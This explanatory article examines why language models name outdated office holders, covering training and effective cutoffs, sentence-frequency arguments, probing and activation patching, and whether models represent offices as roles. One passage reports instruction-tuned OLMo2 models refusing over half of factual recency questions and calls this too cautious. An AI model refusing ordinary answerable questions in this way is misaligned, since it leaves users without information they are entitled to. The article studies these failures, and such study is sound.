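# Outdated office holders in language models: training cutoffs, remedies, and whether models represent offices as roles

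## Offices, their holders and a model's training cutoff

About a month after Friedrich Merz became chancellor of Germany in May 2025, an AI assistant told journalists at Deutsche Welle (DW), Germany's international broadcaster, that the current chancellor was Olaf Scholz. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* also reports an answer that named Jens Stoltenberg as secretary general of NATO, although Mark Rutte had already taken over. Both answers came from tests for the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and its partners in which 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put questions about the news to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

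These assistants run on large language models, programs that learn from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. The text ends at some date, but presidents, ministers and chief executives keep changing, so a model often names someone who has since left office. Such mistakes are easy to check because public records show who held most high offices and when, which makes them convenient for studying how a language model stores facts that change.

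### The holder as a function of time

An office is a position that persists while different people fill it. Each person who fills it is a holder, and the current holder is the incumbent. A tenure is the interval from the day a holder takes office to the day they leave it. For example, the German chancellorship is an office that ten people have held since 1949.

Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, a study of outdated answers in six language models, write facts of this kind as functions of time. Put in terms of offices, an office and a moment go in and one name comes out:

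H(office, *t*) = holder *i*, whenever start *i* ≤ *t* < end *i*

The value stays constant within each tenure and jumps on the day of a handover. For the three most recent chancellors the function looks like this:

| From | Until | H(German chancellorship, *t*) |
|---|---|---|
| 22 November 2005 | 8 December 2021 | Angela Merkel |
| 8 December 2021 | 6 May 2025 | Olaf Scholz |
| 6 May 2025 | still in office | Friedrich Merz |

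The dates come from the chancellery's list, *Federal Chancellors since 1949*. Merz remains chancellor; Euronews' *Deutschlands wichtigster Mittelfinger* (2026) reported on 4 December 2026 that the chancellor had undergone a minor operation on his left hand that day. The "<" in the formula assigns the day of a handover to the incoming chancellor, so 8 December 2021, when Merkel and Scholz each held the office for part of the day, counts as Scholz's.

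The table simplifies how tenures work. The Bundestag, the German parliament, elected Merkel four times, and its *Wahl und Amtszeit der Bundeskanzler* (2026) lists four terms for her, each beginning on the day the previous one ended. They count as one tenure here because the name does not change. According to the same handbook, a chancellor's term always ends when a newly elected Bundestag first meets, but the chancellor must stay on until a successor is appointed if the federal president asks. Scholz was a caretaker in this way for his last six weeks, from 25 March 2025. He had the same powers as before, according to Regensburger Nachrichten, a local news site, and the official list includes those weeks in his tenure.

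Sometimes an office has no holder. Willy Brandt left office as German chancellor on 7 May 1974, and Helmut Schmidt succeeded him on 16 May. Archontology's *Germany*, an online register of office holders, lists the office as vacant in between, with Walter Scheel standing in without a formal appointment. Elbadry and colleagues exclude questions about dates in such gaps. They also exclude years in which the holder changed partway through, since "Who was chancellor in 2021?" has two correct answers, Merkel for the first eleven months and Scholz for the last three weeks.

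### What a model learns, and up to when

During training, a model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) in a text from the tokens before it. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more likely. If many sentences in the training text have "Chancellor" just before "Olaf Scholz", the model becomes more likely to predict that name after "Chancellor".

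The training cutoff is the date after which the training data contains no text. The cutoff holder of an office is whoever held it on that date. GPT-4's cutoff is September 2021, so its cutoff holder for the German chancellorship is Angela Merkel. The six models that Elbadry and colleagues tested have cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024, all within Olaf Scholz's tenure. A model's knowledge of a given subject may stop well before the training cutoff, at a date researchers call the effective cutoff.

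A model can already be out of date when it is released. On 5 August 2025, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) introduced two models whose training data ends in mid-2024. Olaf Scholz, the German chancellor at their cutoff, had left office three months before their release.

A model trained only to predict the next token is called a base model. Given the words "The chancellor of Germany is", a base model continues with a name. Given a question, it may answer, or it may continue with more questions, as if the text were a quiz. Developers therefore train most models a second time, on example conversations and ratings of answers, to produce an instruction-tuned model, which responds to a question with an answer. This second stage uses far less text than the first and mainly shapes how the model responds, so most of what a model can recall about office holders comes from the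 first stage. In experiments, an unfinished sentence therefore suits a base model, and a direct question suits an instruction-tuned one.

After training, a model's weights stay the same until the developer trains it again. When a model answers from memory, it uses only these weights. But it also processes any text supplied with the question in its prompt. If the prompt contains a news report that Merz took the oath on 6 May 2025, a model with a 2024 cutoff can copy the new name from the report. The user can supply dated context, such as today's date or the result of an election. Software can also search for documents when the question arrives and add them to the prompt, which is called retrieval. Neither method changes the weights, so a new conversation without the added text starts from the old information.

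When an assistant with a search tool names Scholz, it is often hard to tell whether the answer came from its weights or from a 2024 article it found. Researchers who want to study what a model learned in training therefore run it without a search tool.

### Three kinds of wrong answer

Suppose that in December 2026 someone asks a model with a mid-2024 training cutoff who the German chancellor is. "Scholz" names the cutoff holder, an answer that is wrong but was correct when the training data ended. "Merkel" names an earlier holder, someone who left office before the cutoff. That mistake is stranger, because the training data includes two and a half years of text written after she left. "Armin Laschet", who ran for chancellor in 2021 and lost, would be a confabulation: an answer naming someone who never held the office. Only the first two answers are outdated, because they were once correct.

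Elbadry and colleagues give an example of each kind of error from Llama 2, a Meta model with a cutoff of September 2022. Asked who governs Pennsylvania in 2024, the model gave Tom Wolf, who was governor at the cutoff, instead of Josh Shapiro, an error they call "obsolete-current". Asked who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, it gave Thomas Tuchel, who had left the club well before the cutoff, instead of Luis Enrique. They call this "stale recall". Their example of "confabulation" is the model's answer for the coach of the Croatian club NK Lokomotiva in 2026, which was Bilić, who appears nowhere in the club's record of coaches, instead of Jelavić.

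To sort the answers, they compared each one with a dated list of holders from Wikidata, a free public database, trying the full name first and then looser matches such as the surname. The same name can fall into different categories depending on the model's cutoff. For example, Merkel is an earlier holder for Llama 2 and the cutoff holder for GPT-4.

When someone has held an office twice, a model's correct answer is harder to interpret. Donald Trump was president of the United States from 2017 to 2021 and became president again in January 2025. A model with a 2022 cutoff that names him as president in 2026 is correct, but perhaps only because it is repeating text from his first term. This problem doesn't arise with the German chancellorship, because no chancellor since 1949 has left office and returned.

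### Questions without a date

The function H requires both an office and a time. "Who is the chancellor?" names only the office, and the present tense sets the time to the moment when someone asks. The right answer was therefore Scholz on 5 May 2025 and Merz two days later. "Who was chancellor in March 2015?" specifies the time, so the right answer is Merkel whenever someone asks.

People assume the current date without noticing when a question leaves it out, because they know roughly what day it is. A model's weights don't track the current date. Its training text includes articles from 2015 that call Merkel the chancellor and articles from 2023 that call Scholz the chancellor, each correct when it appeared. Unless the prompt states the date, nothing in the question indicates which name is right.

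In the broadcasters' test, according to The Standard's *AI not a reliable source of news EU media study says*, ChatGPT answered the question "Who is the Pope?" from the Finnish broadcaster Yle with "Francis", and Copilot and Gemini gave the same answer to two Dutch media outlets. That answer had been correct for the twelve years before Francis died, but Leo XIV had succeeded him by the time of the test.

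### Inside the model

Some experiments examine the computation that produces a model's answer. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. The smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models has 24 layers and the larger has 36. Each layer takes a list of numbers for every token and outputs an updated list. Researchers call the numbers computed during a run activations, to distinguish them from the weights, which are the same in every run.

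The residual stream is the list of numbers a model carries for each token from layer to layer. Each layer adds its output to these numbers rather than replacing them, so information from an early layer can remain available to a later one. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final token into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A higher logit means a more likely token.

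Attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) do the adding. An attention head moves information between tokens. In the sentence "In 2016, the chancellor of Germany was", a head can carry information about "2016" forward to the position of "Germany". Each layer has many heads working in parallel. An MLP transforms the information at one token position at a time. Researchers often connect MLPs with the recall of stored facts, such as the step from "Germany, chancellor, 2016" to "Merkel".

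A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. They run the model on many questions, save the activations at one layer, and label each case with the property, such as whether the office has changed hands since the cutoff. The probe learns one weight for each number in the activations and classifies each case by the weighted sum. Elbadry and colleagues test probes only on facts that they did not use for training, so that a probe cannot succeed by memorising particular offices. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether the model uses it to answer.

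Activation patching tests for use. Researchers take two prompts that differ only in the year, say "In 2016, the chancellor of Germany was" and "In 2024, the chancellor of Germany was", to which a model should reply Merkel and Scholz. They run the first, the clean prompt, and save its activations. Then they run the second, the corrupted prompt, but overwrite the activation at one layer and one token with the saved one. If the output swings from Scholz towards Merkel, the activation at that spot helped to decide the answer. Elbadry and colleagues measure the swing as

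recovery = (*d* patched − *d* corrupted) / (*d* clean − *d* corrupted)

where *d* is, in this example, the logit of "Merkel" minus the logit of "Scholz". A recovery of 1 means that the patch fully restored the clean answer's advantage, and 0 means that it had no effect.

A model that names Scholz as Germany's chancellor in 2026 may have stored only an undated link between him and the title. Or it may represent the chancellorship as a role that different people fill in turn, and lack only information about the latest change.

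## Which outdated names models give, and why

### Cases in the news

In August 2025, journalists at the technology site The Register asked gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, about the 2024 US presidential election. It answered that Joe Biden had won a second term and that "he remains the sitting president as of August 2025", according to Briefly's *OpenAI's open LLMs can't believe that Trump is president*, a repost of the site's story. Donald Trump had won and had been president since January. Other responses included refusals, warnings that the election came after the model's knowledge cutoff, and claims that a nonexistent candidate had won. The journalists could not reproduce the error on the larger gpt-oss-120b.

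OpenAI gives June 2024 as the cutoff for both models. Biden was then president and still running for re-election; he dropped out on 21 July. "Biden" is therefore the cutoff holder, and nothing in the training data could have corrected it. However, the model made up the election victory and its voting details, since no text from before July 2024 reported one. The victory would explain why Biden was still in office in August 2025. That date must have come from outside the training data, most likely from the prompt.

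Other well-known cases involve assistants that had access to newer text, which makes them weaker evidence about memory. Trump took office on 20 January 2025. Three days later, Reuters asked Meta's assistant to name the president (*Meta seeks urgent fix to AI chatbot's confusion*, 2025). Meta AI replied that the current president was Joe Biden, then added that "according to the most recent information available" Trump had taken the oath on 20 January. The model's training data could hardly have included such a recent event, so the statement about Trump presumably came from a search or from text that Meta had added to the prompt. The statement about Biden probably came from the weights. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the error set off an emergency procedure that Meta reserves for urgent faults.

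An assistant that can search the web may give an outdated answer only because it didn't search. US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, on 3 January 2026. Two days later the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, asked ChatGPT about the capture. ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026) attributes wrong answers about such events to inconsistent decisions about when to search.

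In a more recent case, a chatbot described the sitting president as a former president. The US government launched the chatbot on 29 September 2026 as part of a website, America.gov. A user asked whether a president had ever faced criminal indictment, and the chatbot replied that official records showed that "former President Donald J. Trump" had, according to a screenshot reproduced in Raw Story's *Trump's ‘woke’ government chatbot sparks mockery hours after launch for 'betraying' him* (2026). Prosecutors had indicted Trump in 2023, between his two terms, when news reports and court papers correctly called him the former president, so text about the indictments tends to contain that description. The chatbot may have recalled it or, as the mention of official records suggests, copied it from a document. The test may be difficult to repeat, because the White House soon made the chatbot stop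 answering some political questions, as Weissert reported in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (2026).

Each of these stories comes from a few prompts. To measure how often models give outdated names, researchers have to ask about many offices and check the answers systematically.

### Checking answers against Wikidata

A fixed list of correct answers goes out of date. Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2024), in *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, avoided this with DyKnow, a test that fetches its answers from Wikidata when it runs, along with each answer's start and end dates. The name with the latest start date counts as up to date, and any earlier name on the list counts as outdated. Any other reply counts as "irrelevant", a category that includes both confabulations and replies that name nobody.

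DyKnow covers 130 facts, of which 78 are about the heads of state and government of 47 large economies, 24 are about the chief executives and secretaries general of large companies and international organisations, and 28 are about the teams of famous athletes. The researchers chose subjects that training data probably mentions often, so models should do better on them than on, say, the mayor of a small town. The questions use the present tense and give no date.

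The scoring is also generous. The researchers asked each question in three phrasings and counted the model as up to date if any phrasing produced the current name. They counted it as outdated only if no phrasing produced the current name and at least one produced a former name.

They compared the answers with Wikidata as it stood on 18 December 2023. For the 78 political offices, five of the models scored as follows, in order of training cutoff:

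| Model | Training cutoff | Up to date | Outdated | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | September 2020 | 41% | 47% | 12% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | September 2021 | 54% | 43% | 3% |
| Llama 2 Chat (7B) | September 2022 | 46% | 42% | 12% |
| OLMo-1B | early 2023 | 28% | 44% | 28% |
| GPT-4 | April 2023 | 87% | 12% | 1% |

This test used a later version of GPT-4 than the one with a September 2021 cutoff. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the cutoff dates for GPT-J and OLMo-1B, though the OLMo-1B date is strictly the cutoff of the larger OLMo-7B.

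The training cutoff alone does not determine how outdated a model's answers are. If it did, the share of outdated answers would fall steadily down the table, but it barely changes until the last row. Llama 2's training data ran a year later than ChatGPT's, yet its answers were outdated about as often. OLMo-1B, released in 2024, did little better than GPT-2, a 2019 model whose answers were 23% up to date and 45% outdated.

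The simple explanation, that models give outdated names because governments changed after the cutoff, fits the two newer OpenAI models better. The test took place nearly 27 months after ChatGPT's cutoff and fewer than eight months after GPT-4's. Dividing the outdated share by the time elapsed gives about 1.6 percentage points a month for both, as one would expect if most of their errors concerned such changes. At that rate, Llama 2 would have given outdated names for a little under a quarter of the offices, but it did so for 42%. The comparison is crude, since the models also differ in size and training, and DyKnow does not report which errors concern changes before the cutoff. But it suggests that Llama 2 often gave an old name even though its training data contained the new one.

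The models did better on chief executives and secretaries general. GPT-4 gave outdated answers for 4% of them, ChatGPT for 12%, Llama 2 Chat for 21% and OLMo-1B for 33%. But this group has only 24 facts, so a single answer changes a model's result by about four percentage points.

Mousavi and colleagues also counted how often a model's answer changed with the phrasing. ChatGPT was inconsistent on 2.5% of the 130 facts and GPT-4 on 5.8%. Llama 2 was inconsistent on 76% as a base model and 18% after instruction tuning, and OLMo-1B on 80%. Many of these differences may be between two wrong answers. But when one phrasing produces the current holder's name and another the predecessor's, both names are probably in the weights, and which one the model gives depends on the wording. DyKnow scores such a model as up to date, but a user who asks once may well get the old name.

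In one of the test's examples, a model's answer was already outdated when the model was released. The example concerns a footballer's club, but works in the same way as an office. Cristiano Ronaldo moved from Real Madrid to Juventus in 2018, but GPT-J, released in 2021, gave his current team as Real Madrid. Mousavi and colleagues infer that the model learned this from data collected before 2018. It probably did learn the link from old text, but missing data cannot explain the answer, because GPT-J's training data ran to September 2020 and should have included two years of reports about Ronaldo at Juventus.

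### Scoring against the cutoff

DyKnow compares every model's answers with the facts on the day of the test, so it counts changes after a model's training cutoff the same as earlier ones. Van Adrichem and colleagues ran a smaller test that excludes the later changes. They asked for the most recent answer as of the training cutoff, which the training data should contain.

The researchers tested OLMo2-1B and OLMo2-7B, two models from the Allen Institute for AI with one billion and seven billion weights and a training cutoff of December 2023. The test covers 18 facts whose answer changes over time, each phrased three ways, for a total of 54 prompts per model. Base models received unfinished sentences such as "The most recent Chancellor of Germany is", and instruction-tuned models received the matching questions. The researchers sorted every response by hand as "current" if it was correct around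 2023, "behind" if it was real but older, or "hallucinated" if it named no valid holder of the title.

The two base models received 108 prompts between them. They gave the current answer on 4% of prompts (about four), an older answer on 81% and a confabulation on 15%.

That is a very poor result for questions whose answers the training data should have contained, but it is limited evidence about offices because the percentages pool all 18 facts. Only six of those are offices: the US presidency and vice-presidency, the German chancellorship, the Brazilian presidency, and the premierships of Britain and Italy. The others include five Nobel prizes, the host cities of the Olympics, the Oscar for best picture and Merriam-Webster's word of the year. The Nobel committees announce winners every October, so the 2023 laureates had at most three months of coverage before the cutoff, while Olaf Scholz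 had two years as German chancellor. The models may have done better on the chancellorship than on the chemistry prize, but the pooled figures can't show it. Both models are also small, and GPT-4's 87% in DyKnow suggests that larger ones do far better on prominent offices.

The instruction-tuned versions refused to answer 54% of the prompts and confabulated on only 5%. Their share of current answers was 25%. When they named someone, the implied dates were closer to the cutoff and varied less.

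When a model refuses to answer, we can't see which name it would otherwise have given. Refusing to name the latest chancellor is too cautious given that the training data contains Scholz's name, but it may be sensible because the user could be asking years after the cutoff. The rate of refusals also depends on the prompt. In the DyKnow test, ChatGPT at first replied that its last update was in January 2022 and recommended a reliable news source. Mousavi and colleagues therefore added the instruction "Answer with the name only" for the models trained to follow instructions. This produces more names, and presumably more outdated ones, so rates of outdated answers are comparable only between tests that give a model the same freedom to decline.

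### The age of the training data

A dataset that ends in December 2023 consists mostly of text from earlier years. Developers get much of their text from web crawls, in which a program follows links and saves the pages it finds. A crawl from 2023 saves what was online that year, including news articles from 2009, forum threads from 2014 and copies of encyclopaedia entries that nobody has updated.

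The newest events have had the least time to be written about. News outlets report an election result and oath of office at once, but biographies, interviews, textbooks and passing mentions of the new office holder appear over many years. A dataset that ends soon after a handover misses most of them.

Both effects can make a model's effective cutoff much earlier than its training cutoff. *Dated Data*, a 2024 paper by Jeffrey Cheng and colleagues, estimates the effective cutoff using perplexity, a measure that is lower the better a model predicts a text. The method computes the model's perplexity on versions of the same Wikipedia articles from successive months and takes the month with the lowest perplexity as the estimate. If a model's training data contained many copies of an article's 2019 version and few of its 2023 version, the model should predict the 2019 wording more easily.

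van Adrichem and colleagues took the paper's estimates for eight base models and applied the method to five more. On average, the effective cutoff fell 2.7 years before the training cutoff, but the gap varied widely:

| Model | Training cutoff | Estimated effective cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | September 2020 | March 2020 |
| OLMo-7B | February or March 2023 | February or March 2020 |
| RedPajama-7B | June 2023 | June 2019 |
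| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | May 2019 |
| OLMo2-1B | December 2023 | October 2018 |
| OLMo2-7B | December 2023 | September 2018 |

A model trained on newer data can have an earlier effective cutoff. OLMo2-7B's training cutoff is nine or ten months later than that of its predecessor, OLMo-7B, but its estimated effective cutoff is about a year and a half earlier.

For the two OLMo2 models, the gap covers at least one change of holder in all six offices from the factual-recency test:

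| Office | Holder in autumn 2018 | Holder in December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| US president | Donald Trump | Joe Biden |
| US vice president | Mike Pence | Kamala Harris |
| German chancellor | Angela Merkel | Olaf Scholz |
| British prime minister | Theresa May | Rishi Sunak |
| Italian prime minister | Giuseppe Conte | Giorgia Meloni |
| Brazilian president | Michel Temer | Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva |

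A model that answered according to its effective cutoff would get all six wrong, each time with the name of an earlier holder.

The effective cutoff shows which version of an encyclopaedia article a model predicts best, averaged over many subjects. A model can predict the 2018 wording best and still have learned a good deal from later text, so the effective cutoff is not the date where its knowledge ends. When van Adrichem and colleagues estimated the date from the verb tenses that the two OLMo2 models use, the result came within a year of the training cutoff. The weights contain evidence of the later years, but older text may outweigh it when the model has to name a person.

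### Counting sentences

A simple calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose the training data contains 960,000 sentences that complete a phrase such as "the chancellor is" with a name. Of these, 900,000 name the predecessor and 60,000 name the successor. Now take a predictor that sees only this phrase, with no date, and has to divide its probability between the two names. If it gives the predecessor the probability *p*, its total loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

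loss(*p*) = −900,000 × ln *p* − 60,000 × ln(1 − *p*)

The loss is smallest at *p* = 900,000 / 960,000 = 0.9375, or about 94%, which leaves about 6% for the successor. The predictor reproduces the proportions in the text exactly, and all 960,000 sentences may have been correct when written, but the name it gives is now wrong.

How often a user sees the wrong name depends on how the software turns probabilities into text. If it always picks the most likely token (greedy decoding), the user sees the predecessor's name every time. If it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, one answer in sixteen names the successor. If the 60,000 sentences represent the successor's first year in office, the successor would need fifteen years at that pace to match the predecessor's total, even if nobody wrote anything more about the predecessor.

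Real tenures can be nearly as unequal. Merkel was chancellor for 16 years, and by mid-2024 Scholz had served a little over two and a half. If people wrote about the incumbent at a constant rate, Merkel would account for about 86% of those sentences in a dataset that ended then. If they wrote twice as much per day during Scholz's tenure, her share would still be 76%. The actual share could be lower because the amount of text on the web has grown, or higher because people go on writing about former chancellors.

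Words like "current" and "most recent" are of limited help in identifying the present office holder, because writers apply them to each holder in turn, and probably most often to whoever served longest.

Van Adrichem and colleagues counted phrases of the form "In 2008" in the training data for OLMo2, which trains on a large general collection and then on a smaller, curated one. The most frequent year was 2008 in the general collection and 2010 in the curated one, both more than a decade before the cutoff. The years just before the cutoff were therefore not the ones the data mentioned most. The counts do not show when people wrote the text, since an author writing in 2020 can mention 2008.

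A real model uses the whole prompt, not just a single phrase. Suppose 20,000 of the sentences about the successor mention a war that began during the successor's tenure, but only 5,000 of those about the predecessor do. If the prompt mentions the war, the same counting gives the successor 80%. This may be why different phrasings of one question can produce different names. Details in the prompt can also favor outdated information, as with the America.gov chatbot, where a question about indictments led to a description from the years when Trump was out of office.

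Sentence counts cannot fully explain which name a model gives. GPT-4's training data must also have contained far more text about some long-serving predecessors than about their successors, yet GPT-4 named the current holder of 87% of the political offices in DyKnow. Larger models evidently make better use of whatever distinguishes recent text from old text. The sentence counts are best treated as a baseline for a predictor that ignores time, and the small base models seem to stay closer to that baseline.

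### Never seen, or seen and ranked lower

An outdated name can therefore have two different causes. gpt-oss-20b named Biden as president in August 2025 because its training data contained no report of the election result. GPT-J's data should have contained many reports of Ronaldo's move from Real Madrid, but the model still placed him there because the older association was stronger.

The model's probabilities can help distinguish these cases. In the worked example, the successor is the second most likely name, at 6%, so a random sample of fifty answers would have a 96% chance of including it at least once. If the change came after the cutoff, the new holder's name has only the probability it acquired for other reasons, which may be above zero. Friedrich Merz, for example, led the German opposition in 2024, so his name often appeared near the word "chancellor" before he became one. The new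 pope's name is a clearer test. Robert Prevost did not become Leo XIV until May 2025, so a model with a 2024 cutoff would be very unlikely to produce that name.

Changes shortly before the cutoff are hard to place in either group. Liz Truss succeeded Boris Johnson as British prime minister on 6 September 2022, the month in which Llama 2's training data ends. Even if the data runs to the last day of September, it covers only 24 days of Truss's tenure and all 1,140 days of Johnson's. If people wrote about both at the same rate, Truss would account for about 2% of the sentences naming either one as prime minister. Going strictly by the dates, "Johnson" is an earlier holder and the training data extends past the change, but it would contain very little about Truss as prime minister.

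## Fixed pair or role: what an outdated answer can show

A model could call Olaf Scholz the German chancellor in December 2026 because it has only linked his name to the title and has learned nothing about chancellors coming and going. Several other ways of storing the same information would also explain the answer.

### Four ways to store an office holder

The simplest way is a fixed pair, which links an office to one person and leaves out time:

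pair(German chancellorship) = Olaf Scholz

A model that stored only this pair would answer "Scholz" to questions about 2010, 2023 and 2026. If further training replaced Scholz with Friedrich Merz, the model would name Merz for all three years.

A model could instead store several undated pairs of different strength. The chancellorship might have a strong link to Angela Merkel, a weaker one to Scholz and a faint one to Merz. Other words in the prompt add support for one name or another, and the model gives the name with the highest total:

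score(person) = strength(office, person) + support(other words in the prompt, person)

*Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021) compared a model trained without dates with one that also received the year of each text. The model without dates often gave the more common or newsworthy answer from the whole training period, whatever year the question was about. The predictor in the sentence-counting example, which gave a long-serving predecessor 94%, works in roughly the same way.

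A dated table stores a person for each office and year:

table(German chancellorship, 2015) = Angela Merkel  
table(German chancellorship, 2023) = Olaf Scholz

*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) extracts a table of this kind from Wikidata, covering heads of state, heads of government, chief executives, head coaches and chairpersons. It sorts the holders by start date and treats every two consecutive holders as one change, so an office with ten holders, such as the German chancellorship, yields up to nine changes. Such a table gives the order of the holders but not why one replaced another, so an election defeat, a death and a coup all look the same. A model whose table stops in mid-2024 has no entry for 2026, so it must either give no name or repeat the last one.

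A role representation contains the information in the table and adds four things:

- The office survives a vacancy. The German chancellorship still existed between 7 and 16 May 1974, when nobody held it.
- The end of one holder's tenure calls for a successor. A resignation is a reason to expect a new name before anyone knows what the name will be.
- Powers and duties pass with the office to the next holder.
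- The old holder becomes a former holder, who keeps the same biography but loses the powers.

Real models may not fit any one of these descriptions neatly. A model might have something like a role representation of the US presidency but only undated pairs for the coach of a small football club. It might also answer questions about an office's powers correctly but make mistakes about vacancies.

### The argument from outdated answers

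The argument that outdated answers reveal fixed pairs runs as follows:

1. In December 2026 the model names Scholz, who has left office.
2. A model that represented the chancellorship as a role would not name someone who has left it.
3. So the model does not represent the chancellorship as a role.
4. A model that does not represent an office as a role has stored a fixed pair.
5. So the model has stored a fixed pair.

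Step 4 is false, because the model could also have undated pairs or a dated table, but the argument first goes wrong at step 2.

Suppose a professor of German constitutional law spends the two years from mid-2024 to mid-2026 at a research station with no news. When she returns, someone asks her who the chancellor is, and she says "Scholz". She knows in detail how the Bundestag elects a chancellor and what happens when one resigns, but she can't infer from this that Merz replaced Scholz while she was away.

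Duží and Číhalová argue in *Knowing who occupies an office; purely contingent, necessary and impossible offices* that understanding the phrase "the President of the Czech Republic" is enough to identify an office, but finding out who holds it takes empirical inquiry. Nobody could work out from the meaning of the words that the president is Petr Pavel.

The same point holds in terms of probability. An answer supports one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first:

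P("Scholz" | fixed pair) / P("Scholz" | role representation)

A model with a mid-2024 cutoff is likely to answer "Scholz" whether it stores a fixed pair with his name or represents the office as a role and has seen no later news. The ratio of the two probabilities is therefore close to 1, so the answer barely favours either explanation. If anything, "Scholz" counts slightly against undated pairs, which could easily have produced "Merkel".

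The professor knows she has been away, so she would probably say "Scholz, unless something has happened", whereas a model often gives the bare name. The model may have no indication that any time has passed. Van Adrichem and colleagues gave models openings such as "In 2019 there" and recorded whether the next word was in the past, present or future tense. They used the tenses to infer which year each model treated as the current one. Across 13 models, that year was on average 0.85 years from the training cutoff. A model is therefore more like a patient who wakes from a two-year coma and does not know how long it lasted. The patient would say "Scholz" without hesitating, because he applies the right function H(office, *t*) with an outdated value of *t*.

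An outdated answer sometimes hints at more than a fixed pair. When gpt-oss-20b named Joe Biden as president in August 2025, it also invented a victory for him in the 2024 election. Biden's term ended in January 2025, so he would have had to win that election to stay in office, and a fixed pair linking him to the presidency doesn't include that rule. The hint is weak, though, because the journalists had asked about the election, and a model can answer a question about an election by naming a winner without using any rule about terms.

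### Earlier holders

If a model with a mid-2024 cutoff answers "Merkel", the comparison with the professor no longer explains the answer. The professor had two and a half years of news about Scholz before she left, and the model's training data covered the same period. Undated pairs readily explain the answer, since Merkel's 16 years in office left much more text than Scholz's shorter time. A single fixed pair with Merkel's name would also explain it, but the model would then give the same name however the question was phrased. Llama 2's base model often changed its answer with the phrasing in the DyKnow test, which fits poorly with a single fixed pair.

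An answer that names an earlier holder is therefore better evidence than one that names the holder at the training cutoff. It suggests that the model did not use a complete dated table of holders, or looked up the wrong year in one.

Assuming the wrong year could explain an outdated answer from the OLMo2 models, which predict Wikipedia's 2018 wording best. A model with a correct list of chancellors by year would answer Merkel if it took the year to be 2018. However, the OLMo2 models' verb tenses imply a present close to their 2023 cutoff. The explanation therefore works only if a model uses one year to choose a tense and another to choose a chancellor. That is possible, since nothing in training forces the two to agree, but it needs separate evidence.

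A model may also have information about who held an office when, but fail to use it. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* asked each question in two forms, "Who is the…?" and "As of [date], who was the…?", using a date when the newer holder was in office. If a model gives the old name to the plain question and the new name to the dated one, its weights contain the newer fact. The paper found such conflicts in all four models it tested, most strongly for heads of state and chief executives.

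People make similar mistakes. In January 2022 a German newsreader might well have said "Chancellor Merkel" out of habit, then corrected herself. The slip would show that she strongly associates the two words, but it would be little evidence of whether she understands the office. Likewise, a model's answer of "Merkel" is evidence about how it selects a name, but does not show whether it also represents succession and powers.

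### Answers without a hedge

The real evidence may be that the model answers "Scholz" without adding "as far as I know." Anyone who understands that chancellors change should become less sure of the name as time passes, so a model that omits this caveat seems to treat the link between Scholz and the office as permanent.

It helps to ask how unsure the professor ought to be. The chancellorship has changed hands nine times in the 77 years since 1949, or about 0.117 times a year. If changes came at random at this rate, the chance that the chancellor of mid-2024 would still be in office two years later is

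e^(−0.117 × 2) ≈ 79%

This estimate ignores election dates and opinion polls, which the professor would also consider, but it shows that "Scholz" is a sensible bet after two years. For an office that changes hands about once a year, the probability that the old name is still right falls to e^(−2), or 14%. Even then, the old name may be her best guess, because she has no better candidate. If asked for just one name, she will give it, and the listener won't be able to tell that she is unsure.

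Models often face that demand. DyKnow, for example, stopped ChatGPT's disclaimers by telling it to answer with the name only. This instruction changed only the form of the answer. The weights stayed the same, and so did whatever representation of the offices they contained.

Training can have the same effect as that instruction. Quiz questions and encyclopaedia entries mostly give names without qualification, and a model that learns to continue such text learns the format along with the facts. If the example conversations in its second stage of training also pair short questions with short answers, it will sound confident about both chancellors and chemical elements. This explanation is unproven, but it is plausible enough that a confident tone can't show that the model has stored an office and its holder as a fixed pair.

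A refusal or disclaimer does not show that a model represents an office as a role. Instruction tuning made the OLMo2 models refuse more than half of the questions about recent facts, and a model can learn a stock disclaimer without learning anything about tenures. It would be more useful to measure whether a model's uncertainty varies with the office. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* notes that the capitals of US states change far less often than their governors, and that a model's probabilities should reflect this. A model with a good role representation, told that two years have passed since its cutoff, should lose more confidence in its answer about a football club's coach than in its answer about the chancellor. It should lose no confidence in its answer about the first chancellor. If it attaches the same warning to all three answers, the warning is probably a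 stock disclaimer.

### An office as a function from times to persons

The name alone doesn't distinguish the four representations, so a better test has to target something true of the office and false of its holder. Philosophers and linguists have studied that difference for other reasons, and one of the best-known examples concerns the temperature.

The linguist Barbara Partee noticed that the following inference is plainly invalid, as Löbner, in *The Partee Paradox. Rising Temperatures and Numbers*, explains:

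- The temperature is rising.
- The temperature is ninety.
- Therefore, ninety is rising.

It looks like an application of Leibniz's law, which states that if *x* and *y* are the same thing, whatever is true of *x* is true of *y*. From "Rachel's roommate is in the café" and "Rachel's roommate is Monica" it does follow that Monica is in the café. The same pattern fails for the temperature, and Löbner shows that it also fails for offices. His example concerns the US president, but the German chancellor serves as well:

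- The chancellor will change in May 2025.
- The chancellor is Olaf Scholz.
- Therefore, Olaf Scholz will change in May 2025.

The conclusion does not follow if "change" means "be replaced". The English verb is ambiguous, since Scholz could also change in appearance. German has a verb for replacement, *wechseln*, which makes the inference clearly invalid.

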